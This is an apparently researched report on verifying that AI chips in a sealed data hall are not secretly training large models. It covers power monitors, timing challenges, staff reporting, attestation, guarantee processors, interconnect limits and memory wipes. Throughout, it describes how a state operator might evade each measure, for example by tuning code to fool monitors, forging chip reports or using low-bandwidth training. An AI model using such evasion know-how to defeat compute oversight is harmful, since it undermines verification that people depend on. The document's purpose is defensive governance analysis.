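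The verifier has to make sure that no training runs during the recordings, then test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work. It should also record over several days, because a monitor using a reference from a few minutes of one session wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of inference on other days. The facility seal helps keep the recordings valid by showing that nobody has swapped the chip or touched the probe since the verifier made the recordings.

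#### One monitor on every chip

A false-alarm rate that seems low for one chip produces many false alarms across a whole hall. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips in the example hall has its own monitor, each monitor raises one false alarm per 8.8 hours, as Kimpson's did, and the alarms are independent. The hall would then produce 10,000 / 8.8, or about 1,100, false alarms an hour.

A rate estimated from one false alarm is unreliable, and this alarm occurred while the chip was idle. The chip served requests for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson observed no false alarms in that time, but it is too short to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour. At that rate, a busy hall would have 63,000 false alarms an hour.

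Inspectors could not visit the hall for each of these. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites a precedent for short-notice inspections, in which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year.

The verifier could instead wait for many alarms at once. At 1,100 false alarms an hour, about three would start every ten seconds across the hall, whereas a hidden run on 320 chips would keep up to 320 monitors in alarm for as long as it lasted. This would work well if false alarms were independent, but a software update or an unusual burst of customer requests could set off thousands of monitors together. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may not be training, so somebody still has to investigate.

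Kimpson's results resolve some of Scher and Thiergart's doubts about classifying workloads by power use, but not the main one, which is that a state can write any code it likes to imitate permitted work. Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to the monitor, and the one most like permitted work exceeded the alarm threshold only narrowly. An operator that knew how the monitor worked could keep adjusting its code until the alarms stopped. The experiment also used one chip and one small model, while a commercial hall may serve many models and would need recordings of everything it does with them.

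### Giving the chips something to do

A verifier can also send a chip a task that takes up its arithmetic units or its memory, and time the answer. If the answer is late, the chip may have been busy with something else. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, studied four kinds of task:

- **Proof of work.** The chip looks for a number x whose hash H(x) is below a target. If each guess succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p guesses on average. Luck affects any single answer, so the verifier averages over many rounds.
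- **Delay functions.** The chip squares a large number again and again. Each step needs the result of the last one, so extra chips cannot speed up the chain.
- **Matrix multiplication.** This is the arithmetic that makes up over 90 percent of a language model's work. The verifier doesn't have to repeat it. To check that A × B = C, it can multiply both sides by a random list of numbers, which takes thousands of times less work for large matrices.
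- **Memory tests.** The chip has to hash data that should be in its own memory. An H100 can read its full 80 gigabytes in about 24 milliseconds, but fetching the same data from elsewhere in the server takes over a second, so a slow answer suggests that the memory held something else.

The seal makes such a task harder to evade. Without it, an operator might answer with a spare chip while the registered one kept training. In a sealed hall, the verifier can challenge all 10,000 chips at once, so no chip inside is free to help another. The deadline has to be short enough to rule out help from outside.

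The burden on the hall depends on how often the verifier sends tasks. A ten-second challenge every hour takes up 0.3 percent of the hall's capacity, but it also interrupts every customer, and the chips could train for the rest of the hour. The verifier would have to keep 700 spare H100s busy all year to show by this method that they had done nothing else. At 700 watts each, they would use about 4.3 million kilowatt-hours, which costs $430,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Switching them off would be much cheaper. Filling a spare chip's memory with random data would at least leave no room for a model, and a later section covers wiping the memory of working chips.

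Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as rough indicators of use, not proofs. The operator controls the chips that run the tasks, and a delay can have innocent causes. In compute accounting, the tasks are therefore most useful as surprise checks on chips that the operator has declared idle.

### Asking the staff

People who work for the operator can supply evidence that doesn't depend on meters or the operator's software. Large AI projects usually involve hundreds of employees, according to Baker and colleagues. For a secret run in a known hall, those who might know about it include:

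- the researchers who train the model
- colleagues whose permitted work provides cover for it
- the officials who ordered it
- the specialists who defeat the monitoring
- the staff who manage the cluster

The specialists may be especially easy to identify. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students.

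An employee can also provide useful evidence without knowing of a violation. For example, a cluster manager may remember that 300 chips were running in a week when the log lists them as idle. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest showing employees the declarations about their own work, on a computer that both sides supervise but whose screen only the employee can see. The verifier learns whether the declarations match what the employee remembers, without learning the operator's secrets.

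Employees need a safe way to report a mismatch, since the operator may be monitoring their phones and computers. Under one proposal, the operator would have to send all relevant staff to a building that the verifier controls. Each would stay for the same length of time, so the operator could not tell who had reported something. The hall's access records can help the verifier decide whom to invite, although the people who started a secret run may have done so remotely.

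The chance that someone will report an undeclared run is hard to estimate. If 50 people know about a run and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 64 percent. If the operator tells only ten loyal people, each with a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance is about 5 percent. These inputs are invented, but they show why Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear. A run that uses 3 percent of a hall may require few people to know about it.

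Rewards could make people more likely to report undeclared work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information helps collect. Rewards can also encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only after independent confirmation. A report that names particular chips and dates is easier to confirm, because the verifier can compare it with those chips' power readings and rerun the jobs the operator logged for them.

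## Using the chips to attest to what they run

Power meters, network taps and staff all provide evidence from outside the chip. Current data-centre chips can also provide evidence themselves by signing a statement about their identity, settings and software, a process called attestation. Cloud companies already use it because customers who rent a machine in somebody else's building want proof that it is genuine and that nobody has altered its software. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually verify an operator's claims with smaller margins of error than any other method.

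### How a chip attests

Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes the basic arrangement. The device has a unique pair of keys, one secret and one public, and its manufacturer has issued a certificate for them. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. An exchange between a verifier and a chip then goes roughly like this:

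1. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can change loads the firmware, the low-level software that operates the device. The chip hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the result to a protected record called the measurement.
2. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs a report containing that number, the measurement and its firmware versions.
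4. The verifier checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with a list of approved values.

The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report. The measurement is cumulative. If M is its current value and the chip is about to run a program p, the new value is

M′ = H(M, H(p))

where H is a hash function. Later software can add to M but cannot set it back without restarting the chip, so an unapproved program cannot erase the evidence that it was loaded.

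Measuring a program doesn't prevent it from running. Secure boot can block firmware, because the chip refuses any that lacks the manufacturer's signature. Many devices also reject old versions, which may have known flaws. But the operator's own programs run on top of the firmware and need no such signature, so secure boot doesn't prevent training.

Confidential computing adds privacy by using hardware to isolate part of the machine and encrypt its memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what is inside. This protected area is called a trusted execution environment. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil offer AI services that use such environments to keep users' data private from the company running the service (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). A treaty verifier could use the same technology to check how a program handles confidential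 data without seeing the data.

The H100 has the main components needed to attest to what it runs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, NVIDIA fuses keys into each chip at manufacture, the chip accepts only signed firmware, and a trusted environment on the server's CPU checks the chip's attestation reports. The chip can also encrypt its traffic with the CPU. But as of April 2025, NVIDIA's confidential computing did not extend beyond a single server. NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation of chips would do more. A large training run uses hundreds of servers, so a verifier needs reports that cover all of them and the connections between them.

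### What different reports can show

A valid report may support a weak claim or a strong one, depending on what the chip measured.

| Claim | Evidence | What it adds to an intact seal |
|---|---|---|
| This is a genuine chip | A signature from a key that the manufacturer certified | A quicker check of the inventory |
| It is in this place | The time a signal takes to reach the chip and return | Almost nothing |
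| It runs approved system software | A measurement of the firmware, drivers and operating system | More confidence in any logs that this software keeps |
| It runs this particular workload | A measurement that also covers the program, its settings and the model | Evidence about the computation itself |

Inspectors of a sealed hall have already identified its chips, or at least a sample of them. Attestation would let the verifier check all 10,000 chips in the example hall remotely, and again after every repair. It would also expose a counterfeit chip labelled with a copied serial number. These checks make the inventory better and cheaper, but they only identify the chips and don't show what they compute.

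Location checks add even less. They are mainly meant to enforce US export controls, since by one estimate smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who helped assess such checks for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. The researchers assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. GPS, video inspections and inventory software did not.

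In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed answer. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. The operator can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. *Location Verification for AI Chips* calls such methods much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

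That makes pings a promising way to look for missing chips. In a sealed hall, however, the verifier already knows which room the chips are in, so learning that they are within 150 kilometres of a server does not help while the seal holds. A chip can also respond to every ping from the right building while training a prohibited model.

### From approved software to an approved workload

Verifying the system software on an AI chip does not show what the chip is computing, just as verifying that a laptop runs an unaltered copy of Windows does not show what its owner is writing. NVIDIA's drivers support both training and inference, and so does PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models. A report that lists approved drivers is equally likely whether or not the facility is secretly training a model, so, like an unbroken seal, it does not change the probability of a violation.

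To learn about the workload, the verifier can extend the measurement to everything the operator loads. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work on this by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys built into the processors sign a record of the software present at the start, and a temporary key then signs all code and data that the developer loads for training. An auditor who receives the full logs can check that they match the signatures. This is good evidence about the jobs that went through the system, but the developer could still run other jobs without using it.

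The verifier could instead approve one restricted package of software and require every chip to run it. Under an inference-only rule, the package would load models from the approved list, answer requests and do nothing else. Commercial private-AI services already do part of this. Gloria Z describes packages that contain a stripped-down operating system and a single application, with no command line or tools for installing other programs. If the package has no code for changing weights and nobody can add any, its measurement is evidence that the chip was not training.

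Attestation works only if the measurement includes everything that affects the program's behaviour. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design, it heavily emphasised settings and start-up options that the measurement might leave out. If it does leave them out, two chips could report the same approved value but behave differently. The measurement also records only what the chip loaded at the start, and a flaw in the operating system might let somebody alter the program later. Tinfoil deals with part of the problem by also measuring a configuration file, which the first program to run enforces.

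Somebody must also establish what the approved program does. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a program's hash means little until it is tied to something like an audit. Auditors would have to read the source code and confirm that it produces the program with that hash, which is difficult if the developer wants to keep its inference software secret. Baker and colleagues list a related problem as unsolved. Even if the system software is trustworthy, researchers need a protocol for establishing which code a chip is running, and where the model and data are, when the operator tries to hide this information.

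#### Covering the whole chip and the whole hall

Attestation reports usually describe one protected environment, and a chip or server may host several. An operator could attest to an approved service in one and train in another. Gloria Z calls this difference between attesting to a deployment and monitoring a whole chip "the gaping hole in this plan". Her example uses the same number of chips, running at the same speed, as the hall used here. If 1 percent of their capacity is left out of the reports, it can reach the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 100 days at peak speed, or about 290 days at 40 percent utilisation.

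The approved software therefore has to control the entire chip, and every chip has to report. The seal helps with the second requirement. Because the verifier knows which 10,000 chips are in the hall, it can demand a report from each one and notice any that are missing. A secret run on 320 chips would leave 320 reports missing or wrong. Without a trustworthy inventory, the operator could leave those chips off the list.

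A report also describes the chip at only one moment. If the verifier always requested reports at noon, an operator could load the approved package at 11:30 and remove it afterward. The verifier should either request reports at random times with a short deadline or require a protected log of every restart.

Like reruns, attestation reports can fail for innocent reasons. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a single wrong result can cause hardware worth millions to be rejected, and it wants attestation to be reliable enough that nearly all failures indicate something worth investigating.

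### A separate processor to monitor the chip

An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a secret design, so a foreign verifier would find it very hard to audit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving verification to a smaller device. The proposal, known as FlexHEG, is part of a series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency.

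A guarantee processor would sit beside each AI chip or group of chips, and its design would be open source so that any government could study it. A secure enclosure would surround the chips and the processor. The enclosure would show damage if somebody broke in, and a stronger version would also erase the secret keys. The guarantee processor could sign a statement that a model's training had used less than a certain amount of computation, without disclosing the exact figure or the model. Authorised parties could update the rules it checks, which is why the design is called "flexible".

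Petrie and Aarne prefer a version in which all data and instructions for the AI chip pass through a component called an interlock. The guarantee processor can then monitor this traffic without relying on the chip's internal workings. Engineers might add an interlock to existing servers by replacing the network card. But a network card carries only traffic between servers or racks, while chips within a server exchange data over separate, faster links. The replacement card could also read the chip's memory directly, though a skilled attacker might be able to falsify those readings.

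The guarantee processor would work out what the chip is computing from a declared compute graph, a list of operations (such as "multiply these two blocks of numbers") that shows how each piece of data came from earlier ones. The graph is like the operator's workload declaration but much more detailed. To test it, the guarantee processor would recompute random portions of the results while the job was still running. With enough of the graph, software might be able to tell whether the chips were performing gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training, which would directly test an inference-only rule.

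Some operators could declare the whole graph in advance. Many recent models, however, send each token through specialised parts that are selected based on the token, so their operators would have to declare operations as they happened. Petrie and Aarne guess that each chip would generate about 10 kilobytes of declarations per second. In the example hall, that is 100 megabytes per second, or 8.6 terabytes a day. Storing this is feasible, but no single guarantee processor could analyse it all, so the processors would have to share the work. Petrie and Aarne think automatic checking of such graphs would be the most significant advance FlexHEG research could make, and say it still needs substantial research.

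### Counting FLOP across many chips

Enforcing a cap on training FLOP requires less information than a full graph. Each chip's own count is not enough, though, because many chips contribute to one model. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each message carries a single running total, B reports 3,000, and A adds this to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000 instead of the true total of 3,000.

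Petrie and Aarne avoid the double counting by keeping a separate count for every chip:

1. The operator switches each chip off long enough to erase its memory. When it restarts, its interlock takes a new identification number and sets its count to zero.
2. The interlock attaches its whole log to any data the chip sends.
3. The receiving interlock compares that log with its own. It adds any chips that are new to it, and for chips already listed it keeps the higher of the two counts.

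In the example, A first sends the log {A: 2,000}. B works on the data and returns it with {A: 2,000, B: 1,000}. A already has 2,000 for itself, so it only adds B's 1,000, and the sum is 3,000. In general, the computation that could have contributed to a piece of data is

total FLOP = c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> + … + c<sub>n</sub>

where c<sub>i</sub> is the highest count for chip i that has reached the log. Each entry takes about 28 bytes. The log for the example hall would be about 280 kilobytes, and a log for a million chips about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in training.

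The total is an upper limit on what went into the data, because a message counts even if it had no effect on the result. The total can also miss work. If a model makes many attempts at a task and the chip sends on only the successful ones, later failures may never appear in any other log.

Counting would help with one training run disguised as two. When a model leaves the hall, the guarantee processor can sign a certificate containing the log, and a second hall can continue the count from there. To avoid this, an operator could bring the half-trained model back in as "external data" without its certificate. The system could therefore refuse external data unless an auditor had confirmed, for example, that people had written it. Or it could accept only data whose fingerprint somebody had registered months earlier.

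Such a delay can be quite effective. Suppose the cap is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP per run and the delay is 90 days. The example hall could finish each permitted run in 2.9 days, but reaching 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take ten runs with nine delays between them, or 839 days in total, compared with 29 days for one uninterrupted run of that size. The delay would also apply to fresh training data that auditors had not approved, so honest developers would have to plan their data months ahead.

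All of this depends on an accurate count for each chip. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic, but NVIDIA built them for debugging, and firmware can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as the cheapest basis for counting and the weakest against a determined opponent. Detailed counters can also leak secrets, because the number of operations sometimes depends on the data.

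### Why a rival might not trust the chips

The operator has physical possession of the chips, and a state could assign hundreds of specialists to attack them. Researchers have published physical attacks that can extract secret keys from commercial confidential-computing systems. As of 2025, NVIDIA did not claim that its own system was secure against sophisticated physical tampering.

An operator with a chip's secret key could forge reports of approved work while the chip ran something else. For a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP over 90 days, the operator would need to do this for about 320 chips, and for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 3,200. Petrie and Aarne stress the difference between breaking one device and breaking thousands. An attack that works once in a laboratory may be too slow, too expensive or too conspicuous to repeat on that many chips.

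With the manufacturer's help, the operator would not need to attack the chips one by one. Whoever controls the manufacturer's signing keys can certify a false key and produce valid reports for software that never ran, or for a chip that doesn't exist. An agreement that binds both the United States and China needs evidence that both can accept. Because NVIDIA is American, a Chinese verifier would have to believe that Washington had not obtained the company's keys or ordered a hidden change to its chips. An American verifier would have similar doubts about chips from Huawei. An American verifier might accept NVIDIA's reports from a hall in China, but then the Chinese operator would worry about what else the chips could do.

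The two sides could take apart a random sample of chips and compare scans of them with an open design, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for the guarantee processor. But Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only its doping, the impurities added to silicon to make it conduct. The change added no circuits and left the layout as it was, so even an electron microscope would have great difficulty finding it. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and by Cankaya's account they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

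FlexHEG's designers further suggest that three guarantee processors from different manufacturers could do the same calculation and take a majority vote, so a single compromised one could not decide the result. They also suggest using FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, which makes it harder to plant a flaw in the right place beforehand. Neither measure rules out a flaw in the shared design, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a state might help write that design in order to weaken it.

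Perfect security may be the wrong standard, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for making tampering evident, as the IAEA does, rather than impossible. To cheat in secret, an operator would have to alter hundreds of chips and hope that inspectors never examine one. As with false log entries, a random sample of about a hundred would probably include at least one of 320 altered chips, though the inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration.

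### How a seal and attestation protect each other

Most physical attacks take time, tools and access to the chip, all of which a seal can limit. Changing the circuits inside a chip may require a focused ion beam machine, a laboratory instrument that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. An operator would have to bring the machine into the hall or take the chips out, and guards at the boundary would notice either. Tampering with 320 chips would also mean opening at least 40 servers, at eight chips per server.

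Attestation can in turn make up for weaknesses in the seal. If somebody swapped a chip in a camera's blind spot, the replacement would lack the original's secret key and could not sign as that chip. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining the two kinds of evidence across a whole data centre, so that outsiders could check the chips' attestations alongside tamper-evident security cameras and verifiable records of who had access. According to Aarne, much of the technology exists, but as a patchwork without the precise standards that an agreement would have to refer to.

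A seal around the hall does little against people who are allowed inside. The operator's technicians have ordinary tools and good reasons to open servers. Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. At the same rate per chip, the example hall would have about five interruptions a day. Not all of them would require a repair, but technicians would often be working on the servers.

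The verifier could post guards at the racks as well as at the doors. Cankaya assumes monitoring of this kind, with a continuous record of who enters and which devices they touch. The verifier could also put smaller enclosures inside the hall. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures ranging from a single chip to an entire data centre, which would make the sealed hall the largest kind. Larger enclosures are quicker to design, but a breach exposes more chips, and they are more likely to need opening for repairs.

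Enclosing each rack may be a reasonable compromise. At 72 chips per rack, the example hall would need 139 enclosures. Each could include a few spare chips, so that a chip failure would not require opening it. Cooling is difficult because a modern chip can give off 1,200 watts, and the air or liquid that removes the heat has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in.

Guards and enclosures cannot undo earlier tampering. If the operator altered its chips before the inspectors arrived, sealing the facility leaves the altered chips in place. Petrie and colleagues therefore want all parties to be able to monitor how manufacturers make and deliver the enclosures and guarantee processors. The verifier could try to replace some of the chips already in use with ones it selected, but the operator would then have to trust the replacements.

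### Doing without trusted chips

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on building general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rival states can both trust. The reruns in Cankaya's isolated facility don't need such chips, because each side brings its own computers. The two sides jointly inspect only simple parts with no digital logic, such as the fibre splitters, which an inspector can check with a microscope.

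*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a similar approach, in which the verifier's device records commitments to the encrypted traffic leaving the operator's computers. The operator later has to show that a randomly chosen output is close to what a permitted computation would have produced. A closer match leaves less room in the output for the results of secret work.

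For an agreement between the United States and China, Cankaya has the better argument at present. Comparing results from two computers is much easier than proving that a chip contains no hidden flaw, and it works with chips that are already installed. But traffic reveals little about a secret run whose results stay in the hall. Cankaya would add measures such as resource accounting and wiping memory to address this gap. Trustworthy reports from the chips would address it more directly, which is a good reason to continue the research on FlexHEG.

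Existing attestation is more useful where the verifier trusts the manufacturer, as an American regulator might when checking an American company that uses NVIDIA's chips. Petrie and Aarne think states could also use it temporarily to check each other, backed up by tamper evidence, intelligence work and independent sensors. An operator that forged a chip's report would then also have to make the chip's power use match the software named in the report.

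## Restricting the hardware so that training becomes impractical

A verifier doesn't have to find out what the chips are computing if it can arrange the hall so that training a large model would take impractically long. An operator can normally switch to training without moving any equipment. But if the verifier has removed the fast cables that training needs, somebody has to bring them back, and the seal's guards and cameras can detect that.

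### Splitting the hall into groups

Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128. Chips in the same group keep fast links to each other, but each group's links to everything else are very slow. The example hall of 10,000 chips would have about 78 groups.

This affects training far more than inference. In ordinary large-scale training, each group holds a copy of the model and works on different data. After every step, the groups exchange and average their updates, each of which contains one number for each weight. Groups that serve customers only receive requests and send answers, so they have nothing to exchange with each other.

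Suppose each group's outside link carries 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) in each direction, and the operator wants to train a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each:

- 100 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2 bytes = 200 GB per update
- 200 GB / 1 MB per second = 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a strong model needs at least thousands of training steps, one after another. A thousand exchanges of 2.3 days each would take more than six years.

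Text needs much less bandwidth. At the rate in the sample log entry, 128 chips handle about 127,000 tokens per second. A token takes 17 bits if the model's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so the requests and answers together come to 0.27 MB/s.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a group training Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, would exchange 131 gigabytes per second, while a group serving it would need 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s), about 1.5 million times less. They suggest a limit of 125 KB/s. The draft treaty's threshold for linked chips is far looser, at 25 gigabits (about 3 gigabytes) per second. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, the drafters wanted a figure that ordinary people would never exceed by accident.

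*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested the idea on four A100s in two servers. Training sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 KB/s and image generation peaked at around 700 KB/s. The paper recommends a hard limit of 1 MB/s for this setup. The monitoring software ran on the operator's machines, so an operator could easily have falsified its reports. A sealed hall would need a separate physical device, and Amodo Design has prototyped one using programmable network cards.

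The verifier also has to rule out other connections. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter about as fast as a 5G phone might let the group join a training run.

Loading a model is more awkward, because Llama 3.1 would take 75 days at 125 KB/s. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let the operator switch to a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. But unless someone checked what crossed it, the fast connection would defeat the purpose of the slow one, since a 400-gigabit link can carry a 200 GB update in four seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the weights to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that they were allowed before passing them on.

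### Training methods that communicate rarely

Researchers have worked for years on training over slow connections, mostly so that developers can combine distant data centres. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the total change. Groups can also compress what they share by sending only the largest changes, at low precision. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* describes a common way to limit the damage from compression, which is to save whatever was left out and add it to a later exchange.

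These methods now work fairly well. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports results comparable to those of ordinary training. For a model with 5 billion parameters, it cut the necessary bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. That is still about 100 times the 1 MB/s limit, but other methods compress much more. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that its developers trained over the internet, used 146-fold compression with negligible loss of quality, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

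With the same compression, an update for the 100-billion-parameter model shrinks from 400 GB (at four bytes per parameter, the baseline for the 146-fold figure) to 2.7 GB. If a training step takes ten seconds and the groups can compute while they exchange data, the limits slow training by roughly these factors:

| Method | Slowdown at 1 MB/s | Slowdown at 125 KB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Full two-byte update after every step | 20,000 | 160,000 |
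| Compressed update every 30 steps | 9 | 73 |
| Compressed update every 500 steps | none | 4 |

The groups also lose efficiency because their copies drift apart between exchanges. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that a run on 34 small groups is 37 percent as efficient as one on a single cluster, and that a run on 101 groups is 26 percent as efficient. If the example hall's 78 groups were 30 percent as efficient, a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run would take 97 days instead of 29, even with no delay from the links. With the ninefold delay, it would take about 2.4 years.

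The last row of the table may be too pessimistic. Training with 500 steps between exchanges has worked for a model with 150 million parameters, but Scher and Thiergart cite a test at 1.1 billion parameters in which 500 steps did worse than 125. Nobody has shown that such long gaps and strong compression work together on a frontier model. As of 2026, the largest successful decentralised run had reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo with 500 steps between exchanges but without such compression, and its bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s were easy to detect.

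Still, the methods keep improving. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy et al., November 2026) describes a way for each copy to exchange small parts of the model with several others, which gave better results with less communication than the decentralised methods tested against it. A verifier can respond by tightening the limit, but not below what customers' text requires. Scher and Thiergart think text could compress to less than one bit per token. For the sample entry, that would lower the minimum from 270 KB/s to about 16 KB/s, giving the verifier some room to tighten the limit.

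### Models too big for one group

DiLoCo normally requires each group to hold a complete copy of the model. An operator could instead split a larger model across groups, so that each runs some of the layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. These results are much bigger than text. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a 125 KB/s link could pass on about 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression, whereas training Llama 3.1 processed 2.6 million tokens per second. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined this splitting with infrequent, compressed exchanges and a modest loss of quality, but only for models of up to 1 billion parameters.

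Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes making such splitting even harder. Each group would be a single rack of 72 chips, and a router would send requests to racks at random, so a rack that had finished its layers could not reliably reach the rack with the next ones. The company estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours as usual. That multiple could fall to about 25 if the operator could choose which racks shared a router. The company has not built the system yet, and the 350-fold estimate comes from an AI-generated analysis.

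The design is much weaker against smaller models. Lucid Computing would allow each rack 125 MB/s, enough for customers who send many images. A rack has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, and training takes about 8 bytes per parameter by the company's estimate, so each rack could hold a complete copy of a model with up to 1.7 trillion parameters. With Covenant-72B's compression, an update for that model would be about 47 GB and take just over six minutes to send. Random routing would hardly matter, because every rack needs the same averaged update. Lucid Computing says its router and cap would still prevent several racks from training such a model efficiently, but this seems doubtful if the racks use low-communication methods.

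### Training inside one group

A group of chips can also train a model without exchanging anything. The table compares 128 of the example hall's chips, at 40 percent utilisation, with one of Lucid Computing's racks. The rack has newer chips and, by the company's deliberately generous estimate, trains at 2.88 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second.

| Training run | 128 chips in the example hall | One newer rack of 72 chips |
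|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (approval required above this) | 2.3 days | 10 hours |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (banned above this) | 226 days | 40 days |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 6.2 years | 1.1 years |

Bandwidth limits can therefore make a 10<sup>25</sup> run very slow, but they can't enforce the draft treaty's ban by themselves. The 78 groups could also each train a separate model at the same time. Fine-tuning an existing model is even easier because it takes much less computation.

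The groups might not have to stay separate, either. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* mentions an experiment in which researchers got good results by merging specialised models that had each trained for about 10,000 chip-hours. A group of 128 chips takes 78 hours to do that much work, long enough to send the full 200 GB update at 1 MB/s without compressing it.

Smaller groups would make training slower. Sixteen of the example hall's chips would take almost five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. But each group also needs enough memory to hold the model it serves. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 GB at two bytes per parameter, and eight H100s have only 640 GB. About ten chips might be enough to hold a big model, but Scher and Thiergart chose groups of 128 because large groups serve such models more efficiently.

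### Erasing the memory

A group of chips that trains a model by itself for months has to store the partly trained model throughout. The verifier can make this difficult by requiring the operator to erase the chips' memory at regular intervals and then reload only approved models.

The verifier can't simply trust the operator's software to report that the memory is empty. In Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, the machine instead has to prove that its memory is full of something else:

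1. The verifier sends a short random number, from which the machine calculates enough data to fill its memory.
2. The verifier asks for the contents of random locations and sets a very short deadline.
3. The machine can answer in time only if it stored the data. If it kept a secret model in some of those locations, it will not have the right answers.

The data must be slow to recalculate, or the machine could keep its model and work out each answer on request. Each value is therefore a hash of earlier ones:

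L(n) = H(n, L(p<sub>1</sub>), …, L(p<sub>k</sub>))

where L(n) is the value for location n and p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>k</sub> are the places in the calculation that it depends on. In Amodo Design's tests, a processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes within the deadline of one millisecond, while recovering a missing value took at least 65,536. If a machine kept back 0.01 percent of its memory, about 30,000 random questions would have a 95 percent chance of exposing it. At a millisecond each, that takes half a minute, plus the time the verifier needs to work out the right answers, which it can do in advance.

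Amodo Design first tested the method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, and erased more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory. It then measured speeds on a server with H200 chips and scaled the results up to NVIDIA's newer GB200 system. Erasing one compute tray, one of several in a rack, would take about 43 minutes without its storage drives. With 15 terabytes of drives, it could take over 24 hours, because the one-terabyte drive in the test took 95 minutes to fill, so the drives probably have to go outside the group, beyond the slow link.

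All the memory in a group must be full at the same moment, or the operator could move a model from one device to another during the wipe. The bandwidth limit makes this manageable, since the verifier can wipe one group while the others keep serving customers. The two measures also limit how much of a secret model can survive:

data carried past a wipe ≤ link speed × time between wipes

If each wipe takes 43 minutes, the options look like this:

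| Service between wipes | Time lost to wiping | Data that can return at 1 MB/s | Data that can return at 125 KB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 26 percent | 7.2 GB | 0.9 GB |
| 8 hours | 8 percent | 29 GB | 3.6 GB |
| 24 hours | 3 percent | 86 GB | 10.8 GB |
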